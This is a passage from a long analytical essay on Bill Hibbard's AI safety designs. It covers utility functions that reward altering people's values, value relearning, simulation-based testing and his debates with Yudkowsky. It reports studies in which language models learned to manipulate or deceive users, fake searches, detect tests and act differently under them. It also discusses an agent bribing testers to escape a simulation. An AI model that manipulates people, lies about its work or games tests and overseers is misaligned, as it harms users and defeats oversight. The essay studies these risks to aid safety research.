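Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the mathematics. They require training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that it never favors one version of the predictor over another because of what happens when people use its answers. Hibbard's proof depends on much the same condition, since his agent's history is complete before it chooses a program. But Bengio and colleagues also consider an imperfect predictor that comes out of a real training process, which Hibbard's proof doesn't. They prove that

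$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training begins. $C$ limits how much training can increase that share by accident. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

The inequality is only as useful as the estimates of $C$ and $R$. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because causing a disaster would take many coordinated false answers and nothing in the training rewards them, but they don't show this for an actual system. Their result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that people build around the predictor. Hibbard's proof has similar gaps, since it leaves out the surrogates, the users of the report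 and the second agent.

They also distinguish more carefully between what people say and what is true. Their system would record most text in the form "Ann said that she likes fish", and treat whether she likes fish as a separate question. In those terms, Hibbard's second agent bases its utility on predictions of what people would say.

The proposals differ most in how they use what has been learned. Hibbard gives the model to a second agent that is free to pursue whatever future scores best. Bengio's group would use the predictor mainly to help scientists and to check the plans of other systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely consequences. If the estimated risk of harm is too high, a separate program blocks the action.

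Such a check could stop the agent in the earlier example from taking a 10% risk of extinction for a modest improvement in people's lives, because the limit on risk applies however large the benefits are. But somebody has to decide in advance which harms the predictor should look for, whereas Hibbard's model humans can object to anything they notice.

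## How was the machine to be kept from changing the people it serves?

Hibbard's second agent chooses between possible futures using ratings from its models of people, and it can model the same person at different dates. Hibbard first wrote his 2012 formula so that the people living in each future would rate it, which is the natural choice because they would know best what it is like. He saw that this would motivate the agent to alter people, and corrected the formula in the same paper.

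The uncorrected formula for a rating was

$$u_d(z')\,\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

Here $d$ is a person, such as Ann, and $z'$ is one way the world could develop up to some future date. Ann's experiences up to that date are $h_d(z')$, and $u_d(z')$ represents her values at that date. Because both depend on $z'$, the robot can get a higher rating either by improving Ann's life or by changing her values.

Suppose it can help Ann or operate on her brain, with these ratings:

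| The robot's choice | Rating by Ann as she is now | Rating by Ann as she will be |
|---|---|---|
| Help her | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Operate on her brain | 0.05 | 1.0 |

If the future Ann's rating counts, the robot operates on her. A more accurate world model wouldn't stop it, because the altered Ann really would give a rating of 1.0.

In his book, Hibbard called this *corrupting the reward generator* and classed it as a form of wireheading. Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation". In 2012, Hibbard admitted that his earlier happiness proposals had this fault.

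### Asking Ann as she is now

The repair changes one symbol:

$$u_d(z_m)\,\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

$z_m$ is the state of the model at the present moment, so the robot now scores Ann's future experiences by what she values today, which nothing it does later can change. The operation scores 0.05 and helping her scores 0.8, so the robot helps her.

The robot runs two copies of its world model so that present Ann can explore the future evening. One copy stops at the present and contains the Ann who does the rating, and the other stops at the future evening. When this Ann asks to look into the next room, the robot works out what she would see and hear there in the future copy and passes the pictures and sounds to her. This continues until she gives a numerical rating.

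The robot may also be unsure what Ann is like now, in which case it averages over the possibilities:

$$u_d(h_x)\big(h_d(z')\big) = \sum_{z_x} P(z_x \mid h_x, q_m)\; u_d(z_x)\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

$q_m$ is the world model, and each $z_x$ is a hidden history that fits the record $h_x$. If there is a 70% chance that Ann would rate a future full of fish dinners 0.9 and a 30% chance that she would rate it 0.4, her expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

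Averaging over everybody the agent serves then gives what Hibbard called a *three-argument utility function*:

$$u(h_m, h_x, h')$$

The agent learns its world model from the record $h_m$ and predicts how people with the values they hold at the end of $h_x$ would rate the history $h'$. Hibbard's acting agent sets $h_x = h_m$, so the future is rated by people's current values. Setting $h_x = h'$ would restore the original fault, because the agent could then raise its ratings by changing people's values. Having $h_x$ as a separate argument also lets an agent use one model to compare how Ann would rate the same week before and after something happened to her, which Hibbard relied on later in the book.

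The repair protects Ann only if her present self can tell what has been happening. Hibbard's viewer shows her a short interval at the end of the future, when the altered Ann is cheerful. Suppose present Ann rates the scene 0.05 if she notices the operation and 1.0 if she doesn't. The robot will operate if her chance of noticing is below about 21%, because her expected rating is then above 0.8. Hibbard thought that exploring a scene would reveal a great deal about people's health, freedom and happiness, but an operation designed to make people happy will make the scene look good on happiness at least.

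### Births and deaths

As in the 2008 version, the agent could also gain by building minds that are easy to satisfy. If Ann and Ben both rate a future 0.5, eight new minds that rate everything 1.0 would bring the average to 0.9. Hibbard fixed the list of people at the moment the acting agent starts, so the new minds raise the score only as far as Ann and Ben like having them around.

If the list were fixed, people born later would never get a vote. A child would matter to the agent only because people already on the list cared about the child. Hibbard suggested that the agent update the list from time to time, adding anyone the people on the previous list agree is human. He wanted this to include beings that come into existence in some new way but still deserve a vote.

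The dead stay on the list with a rating of 0. As in Hibbard's earlier designs, this keeps the agent from gaining by letting unhappy people die.

Hibbard considered dropping people from the average only after they had died, just before the agent planned its next action. Each plan would then still count everyone who was alive when the agent made it, so the agent would have no incentive to cause deaths. He rejected this because it would create another inconsistency between the agent's definition and its utility function. Keeping the zeros for dead people does little harm, since they lower the average in the same proportion whatever the agent does next.

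The rule has a gap, however. In the book's equations, a rating is automatically 0 if the *rater* is dead on the date from which the agent takes people's values. In the repaired design that date is the present, when Ann is alive, so her rating of the future in which she is dead is not automatically 0. She would probably rate that future low. But if she saw her grandchildren thriving in it and gave it 0.7, she would be favoring it over a future in which she survives and rates her life 0.6.

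### Values that go out of date

Present values eventually become outdated, so Hibbard had the agent relearn them periodically, perhaps at every time step.

This can give the agent a reason to change people before the next update, depending on how it plans. Suppose the robot relearns Ann's values every evening. If it plans as though the values she holds tonight will be used to rate every future evening, it expects 0.05 an evening from the operation and 0.8 from helping, so it helps. But if it foresees that each evening will be rated by the values Ann holds just before it, it expects the operation to earn 0.05 on the first evening and 1.0 on every evening after that. Without discounting, the operation earns a total of 4.05 over five evenings, compared with 4.0 for helping, and its lead keeps growing.

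The 2012 agent plans in the safer way, as if people's current values were permanent. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF (reward function) optimization*. Such a robot has no incentive to change Ann before the next update. It may still change her as a side effect, because it counts the change as a loss only if present Ann does.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes two standards for such a learning process. It is *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns to value depends only on facts outside its control, and *unriggable* if the agent can't push the result toward values it would prefer. The paper also warns that a small change to the environment can make a learning process open to manipulation. For example, the robot can't control what Ann values today, but it can affect the values it will learn from her next month.

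### A filter for altered people

Hibbard accepted that relearning people's values could bring back the incentive to modify people. His self-modeling agent, which learns the value of its past actions from its own record, scores each action by the values people held just before it, and he wrote that this would encourage such modification. The danger is less direct than he suggested, because the robot would still score the operation itself by the unaltered Ann's values, at 0.05. But it would score everything it did afterwards by the altered Ann's values, so an agent that planned for those later scores would have an incentive to operate.

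He therefore added a filter. The agent takes the events that followed an action and scores them twice with the same world model, once using people's values just before the action and once using their values at a later step $n$:

$$\delta(n) = \text{score with values at step } n \; - \; \text{score with values before the action}$$

A positive $\delta$ means that people have become easier to please. In the example, $\delta$ is 0 if the robot helps Ann and 0.95 if the robot operates. When $\delta$ doesn't meet a condition the designers have chosen, the agent records the action's value as 0.

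Hibbard offered the designers a choice of conditions. The strictest is that $\delta$ must never be positive. A looser one is that its average must not be positive, and another is that a straight line fitted to its values over time must not slope upward. Suppose a subtler treatment makes Ann harder to please on the first evening, with a $\delta$ of −0.3, and slightly easier to please on every later evening, with a $\delta$ of 0.1. The treatment would violate the strictest condition on the second evening, the slope condition on the third, and the average condition only on the fifth.

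The filter compares people before and after an action but does not identify what caused the change. If Ann recovers from a bereavement and starts to enjoy her evenings more, the filter treats whatever the robot did beforehand as tampering. It would reject teaching her to appreciate music for the same reason.

Deaths distort the filter in the other direction. Someone who dies after the action contributes 0 to the later score, which lowers $\delta$. If 1% of people die in a year and their ratings would have been 0.6, the agent could raise everyone else's ratings by about 0.006 a year just by making them easier to please, and still pass the filter.

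### Which version of a person should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight answers to this question. In their mathematical model, an AI's actions can change a person's values as well as the rest of the world, so a designer has to choose which values to use when scoring each step.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now rates being shown them −100, but he would rate it +100 if they turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If each step is scored by the values Bob holds at that step, the AI loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so its total is positive by the third. Hibbard's first formula has the same fault, in that the AI can gain by changing the person's values.

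Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of values and can't return to the original set. If the change raises the average reward the AI can get in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause it. Hibbard's agent would be more prone to this because he wanted it to give great weight to the distant future. Planning only for the short term wouldn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, raise the reward immediately.

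Hibbard's repair corresponds to scoring everything by a person's initial values, which protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, its best plan is to keep him one and to revive his interest if he loses it. Carroll and colleagues warned that periodic retraining might not change this, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories at each update.

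An AI that is rewarded according to people's initial values can even be rewarded for changing those people. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI serving his initial values encourages him to become a poet and remain one, while his later self rates every step −10. Hibbard's repair therefore removes the direct reward for changing people's values, but the agent may still change them while pursuing something people want now.

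The robot could compromise by giving weight to both versions of a person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to combine a person's past, present and future values, with a weight on each. If the robot weighted only the present and future Ann, it would operate once the future Ann's share of the weight exceeded about 79%. Choosing the weights is therefore much the same problem as choosing the rater.

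The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues considered lets an AI act only if every possible version of the person would rate its plan at least as highly as doing nothing. If present Ann rates doing nothing 0.5, this rules out the operation, though the AI may still help her in ways that no possible Ann objects to. The two Bobs disagree so completely that the AI can't do anything for either of them. Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight rules either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

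### Would people approve of changing?

In his 2019 comparison of his work with Russell's, Hibbard agreed that nobody should use AI to engineer people's preferences. He called it "an interesting question" how current people would value futures in which their values have changed, but he didn't try to answer it.

His design lets people judge for themselves how they should change, which works well for changes they already want, such as becoming more patient. But people with a prejudice may give low ratings to futures in which they have lost it, even if they lost it by listening to good arguments. The agent would then try to keep those arguments away from them, and at the next update it would find the prejudice still there. Relearning was supposed to free the agent from outdated judgments, but it can't do that if the agent prevents people from changing their minds.

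How often an agent relearns a person's values also matters. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An agent that relearned her values once a month would keep refusing until the next update, while one that relearned them constantly would place the order at once, unless she still wanted to be held to her earlier instruction. On either schedule, the agent would not consider why she changed her mind.

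*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that how an AI should respond to a change in people depends on the reason for the change. It ought to follow changes that come from careful deliberation and may ignore some others, so its designers have to understand how a change came about. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a standard based only on satisfying people's expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

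Hibbard's viewer has a similar limitation, because it shows model Ann the final state of a future, not the events that lead to it. Designers could have the agent also show her how her values changed. She might then accept a change that came from reading a book but reject the same change if it came from surgery.

### How fast should the machine relearn?

Even an AI with no incentive to influence people could hold them back by continually serving an old picture of what they value. Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind modeled this. Each simulated person has a personal assistant, and three influences matter most. People adapt toward whatever values suit their changing society, at a rate $w$. The assistant updates its picture of their values at a rate $\lambda$, and its advice pulls them back toward that picture with strength $\alpha$. If society changes at a steady speed $v$, people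 end up behind it by

$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

The simulations' default settings were $v = 0.002$, $w = 0.05$ and $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$. By this formula, people would lag by 0.04 without the assistant's influence and by 0.08 with it. The lag would fall to 0.048 if the assistant relearned five times as fast, and rise to 0.24 if it relearned five times as slowly. Faster relearning removes most of the assistant's effect but never all of it.

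Tomašev and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 people in which society changed suddenly. Recovery times rose sharply when the assistant's influence was above 0.25 and its learning rate was below 0.1. After an extreme change, people with weakly influential assistants ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones ($\alpha = 0.5$) remained badly adapted. The badly adapted people kept using their assistants heavily because each assistant still agreed with its user.

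These results follow from assumptions about how people respond to AI, not from observations of real users. The model also assumes that some values suit a society best, which doesn't make them morally right. But the model gives a reason for frequent updates that Hibbard didn't mention. The longer his agent waits between updates, the more it may turn people's old values into their future ones.

### Models trained to win approval

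A machine can change people without surgery, by talking to them. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information about people, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. They also cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

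Ordinary training methods can reward this kind of influence. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning serve whatever values users have at each moment, and the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles scoring by the values a person ends up with. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so the model can get a higher rating by persuading the rater that the answer is good. Both methods are closer to Hibbard's uncorrected formula than to the corrected one.

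In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent, if those users rewarded encouragement. It also learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior.

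One experiment comes close to Hibbard's problem because the model could influence the experience its user would later rate. The users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave the rest of the conversation higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that this setup was unrealistic.

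They also tested a population in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from clues about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. A machine can gain by influencing only the most suggestible people, and the others may never see anything to object to. That could undermine Hibbard's early hope that a general human consensus would keep the machine in check.

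Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on these tests but did little to prevent the change, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

Williams and colleagues then had another language model judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This gave them a judgment that the conversation had not influenced, which is roughly what Hibbard wanted from present Ann. The filtering often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of their trips, which the judge was less likely to detect. For example, the model asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

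## How was the design to be tested before it was allowed to act?

A fault in any part of Hibbard's design could be disastrous, so he wanted people to see what such a machine would do before it was allowed to act. In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), he proposed running a candidate agent in a simulated world and letting its designers explore the futures it produced. He revised the proposal in his 2015 book.

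The idea came naturally to the author of Vis5D. He wanted designers to explore a simulated society as scientists explore a simulated storm.

### From a model to a set of futures

The test begins with the first agent of the two-stage architecture, which observes the world without acting and produces a model of it. The test system gives every possible action and observation a simulated counterpart, so that "serve soup" becomes "serve simulated soup". It translates the whole record of the world into these counterparts and learns a model from the translation, which replaces the world during the test.

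The designers then supply a candidate agent, with its utility function and discount rate, and choose a date for the simulation to end. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the system draws the next observation at random, using the model's probabilities:

$$a' = \pi'(h') \qquad\qquad o' \text{ with probability } \rho'(o' \mid h'a')$$

Here $h'$ is the simulated history so far, $\pi'$ is the candidate's policy and $\rho'$ gives the model's predictions. If the model gives simulated Ann a 70% chance of smiling at soup, she smiles at it in about seven runs out of ten. The agent can affect anything the model represents, including the simulated people, but it controls nothing outside the simulation and nobody talks to it.

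Because each run involves chance, the system runs the simulation many times. After the runs finish, it fills in the parts of each simulated world that the agent didn't observe, and people look at the results only after that. For viewing them, Hibbard imagined a cross between Vis5D and Google Earth. Users would zoom in on a town, move backward and forward in time, and compare several runs side by side at the same place and moment. Icons would mark particular people and show facts about them, and the system would calculate statistics on matters such as health, wealth and intelligence.

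Unlike the viewer in which model Ann rates a possible future, this one shows more than a short interval at the end, so designers could watch the robot operate on her brain. But they would have to find the evening of the operation among everyone's lives in the simulation, and the statistics might not help, since the altered Ann could be healthy and no poorer than before. The icons could also mislead designers, because a photograph of a healthy John Smith might fool both the viewer and the agent's utility function if both used the same recognition software.

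Hibbard expected designers to use what they saw to compare utility functions and discount rates, and presumably to reject those that led to bad futures. He set no standard that a candidate had to meet and didn't say who would decide whether to release it.

### How far can the simulation stand in for the world?

The simulations would show the future that the agent expects to bring about, which is enough to expose many bad goals. Hibbard did not claim that they would predict the future accurately. A robot that means to make Ann content by surgery will do so in the simulation even if the model is wrong about unrelated facts.

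The test is much worse at exposing bad beliefs. In the 2012 version, the agent plans with $\rho'$, the same predictions that drive the simulation, so only chance can surprise it. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. In a simulation run from that agent's model, the pistol works as a hair dryer, and the agent dries its hair unharmed. Designers could run the agent in worlds built from rival models, but Hibbard didn't include this step.

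The end date causes another distortion. For reasons of safety, the 2012 paper requires the candidate's utility to be zero after the simulation ends:

$$u'(h') = 0 \quad \text{whenever } |h'| > \textit{future}$$

An agent with this cutoff won't make sacrifices that pay off only later. Take the treatment that makes Ann miserable for ten evenings and content with anything afterwards. At a discount rate of 0.99, with soup earning 0.5 an evening, the robot prefers the treatment if it has no end date. In a test lasting $N$ evenings, it prefers the treatment only if

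$$0.99^{10} - 0.99^{N} > 0.5\,(1 - 0.99^{N})$$

This is true from $N = 22$ onward, so in a three-week test the robot serves soup every evening and looks harmless, while in a test one day longer it treats Ann at once. Hibbard recognized that behavior near the end of a test would be misleading, for a length of time that depends on the discount rate. He advised setting the end date beyond the period that the designers care about. This is hard because he also wanted the agent to give great weight to the distant future.

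### Could the agent act on the people watching?

Hibbard took seriously the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that information will inevitably flow in both directions between a simulated world and the real one. The model comes from a record of the real world, so it may include the system that people have built for testing agents. The agent may then work out that it is inside that system.

An agent whose utility function referred to the real world might use its simulated actions to manipulate the testers. Hibbard therefore required a utility function that refers only to the simulation. For example, the utility of a robot under test would depend on the simulated Ann's dinners, not the real Ann's.

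Even this robot might try to bribe the testers. It could leave a message on a simulated wall, offering to make them rich in the real world if they let it out and improved simulated Ann's appetite. Hibbard had two safeguards against this. Nobody looks at a simulation until it is complete, so a tester would read the message too late to change anything in that run. The cutoff also means that the robot gains nothing from later events, and Hibbard's proof that an agent keeps its goals suggested that the robot wouldn't rewrite itself to start caring about them. He saw that agents in simulations running at the same time might still influence one another through the users, and he wrote of these risks, "I do not claim they are completely resolved."

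The 2015 version drops the cutoff, perhaps because it also covers agents that have no utility function and work by logical proof. In it, Hibbard argued that an agent able to discover that it is in a test would also discover when the test ends and that nobody watches before then. The safeguard therefore depends on what the agent knows, since an agent that learned about the testers but wrongly expected them to be watching would still have a reason to offer the bribe.

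The recordings could also influence people without the candidate intending it. A candidate that gains by persuading simulated people will develop arguments that work on them. The more accurate the model, the better those arguments will work on the designers who play back the recordings, even if they wait until the run is over.

Hibbard thought the greatest risk came from the testers. Even without being offered a bribe, they would know that a powerful agent could serve their private purposes if they connected it to the real world. He compared the problem to the safety of nuclear weapons, where people may be the weakest link. In the book, he recommended publishing the test results and making this temptation a prominent concern among everyone who develops and tests AI.

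### Would it behave well only because it was being tested?

Hibbard argued that an agent tested in a simulation would not fake good behavior in order to be released. He said that the opposite view treats the agent like a human prisoner. A person confined to a simulation would want to get out because human motives concern the real world, but an agent whose utility function refers only to the simulation has no more reason to escape into our world than we have to escape into its world.

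That follows from his definitions, but it makes the tested agent slightly different from the one people will release. Before release, the designers have to replace the simulated Ann in its utility function with the real one. This is simple in Hibbard's mathematics, where every simulated action and observation has exactly one real counterpart, but hard in a neural network, whose goals, if it has any, are spread through billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Designers can't limit such a system's goals to the simulation during the test. If training has given it a goal in the real world, and it recognizes the test, it may fake good behavior.

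Current models can often recognize tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, and that each company's newer models are better at it than its older ones. But a model that has this ability may not use it.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. So at least some of the gap may come from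 models wrongly guessing what the testers want, without trying to deceive anyone.

### Estimating failure instead of proving safety

In an April 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, Hibbard said that he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem and would publish one if he did. His book explains why he didn't expect to find one. The researchers Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had argued that building AI more intelligent than humans without a provably safe design risks disaster, though they admitted that the mathematics would be formidable. Hibbard thought the obstacles went beyond difficult mathematics.

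A proof of safety has to be about people, who are part of the physical world. The machine has only a model of that world, based on limited observations, limited computing power and an arbitrary initial choice of which explanations to favor, so whatever it proves about people is only probably true. Even the laws of physics are unsettled, which also weakens proofs about the machine's intentions, since those are physical too, as Hibbard had pointed out in 2008.

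Stating the goal in logic doesn't help much. A rule against killing people or allowing them to be killed may be impossible to obey, for example when a hitman is about to shoot someone and killing the hitman is the only way to stop him. Designers could instead tell the machine to minimize the number of deaths, but a real machine can solve that optimization problem only approximately.

He also doubted that machines built to reason by proof would be intelligent enough to matter. In his 2015 interview with Muehlhauser, he agreed that logical deduction offers a better chance of proving safety than statistical learning, but said he knew of no compelling AI system based on deduction. The successes he could point to, such as DeepMind's Atari player, had all come from statistical learning.

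A proof can still rule out one kind of failure under stated assumptions, as several of Hibbard's do. But he noted that chip makers test their processor designs even when they have proved them correct, and a superintelligent machine would be vastly more complex than a chip.

Hibbard proposed that designers estimate how inaccurate the machine's world model is and how much error this causes in the utility function. They would combine the result with estimates of the machine's other errors, and let the machine act only when they had enough confidence in it. He gave no formula for combining the errors and specified no acceptable level of risk.

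Repeated simulations could supply part of the estimate, but detecting rare disasters requires a great many of them. If one future in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time, and 3,000 runs will still miss it about 5% of the time. If one future in a million does, designers would need about three million runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. More runs would not correct a mistake in the model, because every run uses the same model.

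OpenAI now makes estimates of this kind for chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the replies that showed misbehavior and compared the rates with those after release. Using real conversations also made the test harder to recognize. When asked, a model labeled ordinary tests as tests almost every time, but it labeled the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones.

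Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But when a rate changed by at least half, the forecast was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The worst error was for a trick in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live system.

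Their method simulates a single reply in a conversation that has already taken place, so it needs no model of society. For the same reason, it can't show how people's lives would turn out after years with the machine, which is what Hibbard most wanted to see.

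## What did Hibbard concede, to whom, and what did he keep?

Hibbard withdrew his original proposal in two steps. In June 2006 he gave up hard-wired recognition of human happiness, and in September 2012 he admitted that a machine rewarded for satisfying people would alter them. Both times he kept much of the proposal, including some of what his critics most disliked.

### June 2006: hard-wired recognition

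On 12 June 2006, a week into the argument over the draft chapter that quoted the 2001 column, Yudkowsky suggested how Hibbard could properly retract his mistake. He said Hibbard should let it stand in print as a warning to others and ask only for a footnote saying that he now agreed it was "a terrible idea".

Hibbard repudiated the statement that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired, but said only that his newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly machine. He already doubted that a proof was possible, so he thought "more likely" was about the best anyone could claim. He said he would intervene if somebody tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column, though he saw no chance of that.

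Hibbard kept reinforcement learning, with collective long-term human happiness as the basic value. He defined reinforcement learning broadly enough to include evolution, in which survival reinforces mutations, and science, in which successful predictions reinforce theories. He therefore didn't count the failure of one algorithm, such as the neural network in the tank story, as evidence against the framework. He asked Yudkowsky to show in general either that reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence, or that it can produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness.

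If Yudkowsky preferred to use an example, Hibbard wanted it to be a strong one, in which the machine had the safeguards of Hibbard's 2004 paper. The machine should also get no extra reward just because the number of people changed, and should model how people affect one another's happiness. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The comparison was harsh, but Hibbard later accepted that a machine with all of them could still increase its reward by altering people.

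Yudkowsky was equally critical of his own early work. Hibbard had said that Yudkowsky surely hadn't repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*, his long 2001 design document. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct.

### September 2012: altering people

Hibbard made the second admission in a short note on his website. He quoted the bargain from his 2008 paper and wrote that the AI "will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. He said that *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the paper that introduced model humans, superseded the 2001, 2004 and 2008 versions of his proposal.

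Hibbard described the error as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and credited page 239 of Hutter's 2005 book and Dewey's 2011 paper. Reinforcement learning may well produce intelligence, but a machine that gets its reward from people can often get more by manipulating them. This was the second kind of demonstration Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky for, and Hutter's warning was already in print when he asked.

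Hibbard didn't credit the people who had raised the objection with him directly, Yudkowsky in 2003 with the euphoria drug and Powell in 2006 with the pleasure centers. He had answered Powell by appealing to long-term life satisfaction, but he now expected the machine to produce that satisfaction by modifying people, which conceded Powell's point.

The reason may be innocent. Hutter and Dewey had stated the problem for reward-seeking agents in general, within the theory that Hibbard was using by 2012, and a researcher would naturally cite them ahead of a mailing list.

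Hibbard repeated the admission in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which he released in November 2014, and again cited Hutter and Dewey. He softened the wording slightly, writing that the 2001 proposal "may cause AI agents to alter humans", whereas in the note he had written that the AI "will" modify people. In another chapter he did credit Yudkowsky, as someone "at the forefront of warning" about machines whose instructions leave out social norms. His example was a machine told to play chess as well as possible, which might dismantle human bodies to build more circuits.

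### The prize, and what others made of the revision

Three months after the note, the Singularity Institute gave *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* its Turing Prize (not the Turing Award) for the best safety paper at a conference in Oxford. According to Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, the prize marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and the institute meant it for work that both raises awareness of AI's dangers and makes technical progress against them. Hibbard told Hobson that he wasn't trying to create AI and compared his work to studying climate change.

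The institute was Yudkowsky's, and Hibbard had published critiques of its ideas in 2003 and 2005. According to Hibbard's dated list of his work, he became one of its research associates in the same month as the prize. The institute then changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the 2015 edition of his book lists both MIRI and the University of Wisconsin as his affiliations.

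The prize is good evidence that his former opponents thought the new design was progress, but not that they thought the problem was solved. Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that there were "no proposed full solutions even in principle" for building a superintelligence that wants good outcomes.

Yudkowsky also kept using the smiley-face example. His *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) cited the 2001 column and one of Hibbard's e-mails. In the 2015 essay, he retold the story without naming Hibbard and applied it to any machine that learns values from labeled examples. This version doesn't depend on the design Hibbard had abandoned, but Yudkowsky didn't discuss whether Hibbard's new design avoids the problem.

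In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for making advanced AI safe. Their corrected reference list includes the 2001 column, the 2012 note of error and Hibbard's three technical papers of 2012. They warned that a machine programmed to maximize the satisfaction of human preferences might modify people's brains to make their desires easy to satisfy, the fault Hibbard had admitted. They also rated value learning, the general approach he had moved to, as one of the two most promising approaches in the long term.

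### Is the smiley-face objection moot?

In the September 2012 note, Hibbard stood by his old rebuttal of the smiley-face argument. He added that the argument was moot because he had now admitted the "true error" in the 2001 idea.

He was partly right, because nobody should build the 2001 machine, so a second fault in it makes no practical difference. But the two faults are separate. A machine that alters people has recognized them correctly, while one that makes smiley-faces has mistaken the faces for smiling people. That mistake still matters if a later design will recognize people in the same way.

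Hibbard's simplest model-based utility functions have the same steering, because the agent may match a description such as "John Smith is healthy" to the wrong part of its model.

The full 2014 design is much better protected. If the kitchen robot considered filling the kitchen with smiling dolls, the smile scorer in the 2001 design would give each doll a 1. In the 2014 design the dolls' smiles don't count, because the robot takes its ratings only from people on a list, as they are now. Model Ann would see the dolls and give the evening a low rating. Hibbard introduced present-day raters to stop the machine from altering Ann, but they also stop it from replacing her with dolls.

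Hibbard's best reply, which he didn't make in the note, comes from the design in his book. There the agent questions its model humans, and their answers supply the information that Yudkowsky had said was missing from the pictures. Whether a molecular smiley-face counts as a smile depends on what Ann would say, which is a matter of fact that a more intelligent machine should predict more accurately. Hibbard had insisted since 2003 that intelligence would solve the problem. This is largely right for a machine whose goal depends on its predictions of people, though it was wrong for one with a fixed smile scorer.

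Hibbard's first agent learns about people before the second agent exists, which also helps. A machine that learns what people want only after it has acquired other goals, and the power to pursue them, may never act on that knowledge.

The objection still applies in a weaker form. In practice, the robot treats whatever answers on the channel that the designers labeled "Ann" as Ann, so if her son has been answering her messages, the robot will serve her son. The robot's training record may also contain her reactions to thousands of dinners but none to molecular machinery, so several models could fit the record equally well and still give different predictions of what she would say about such machinery.

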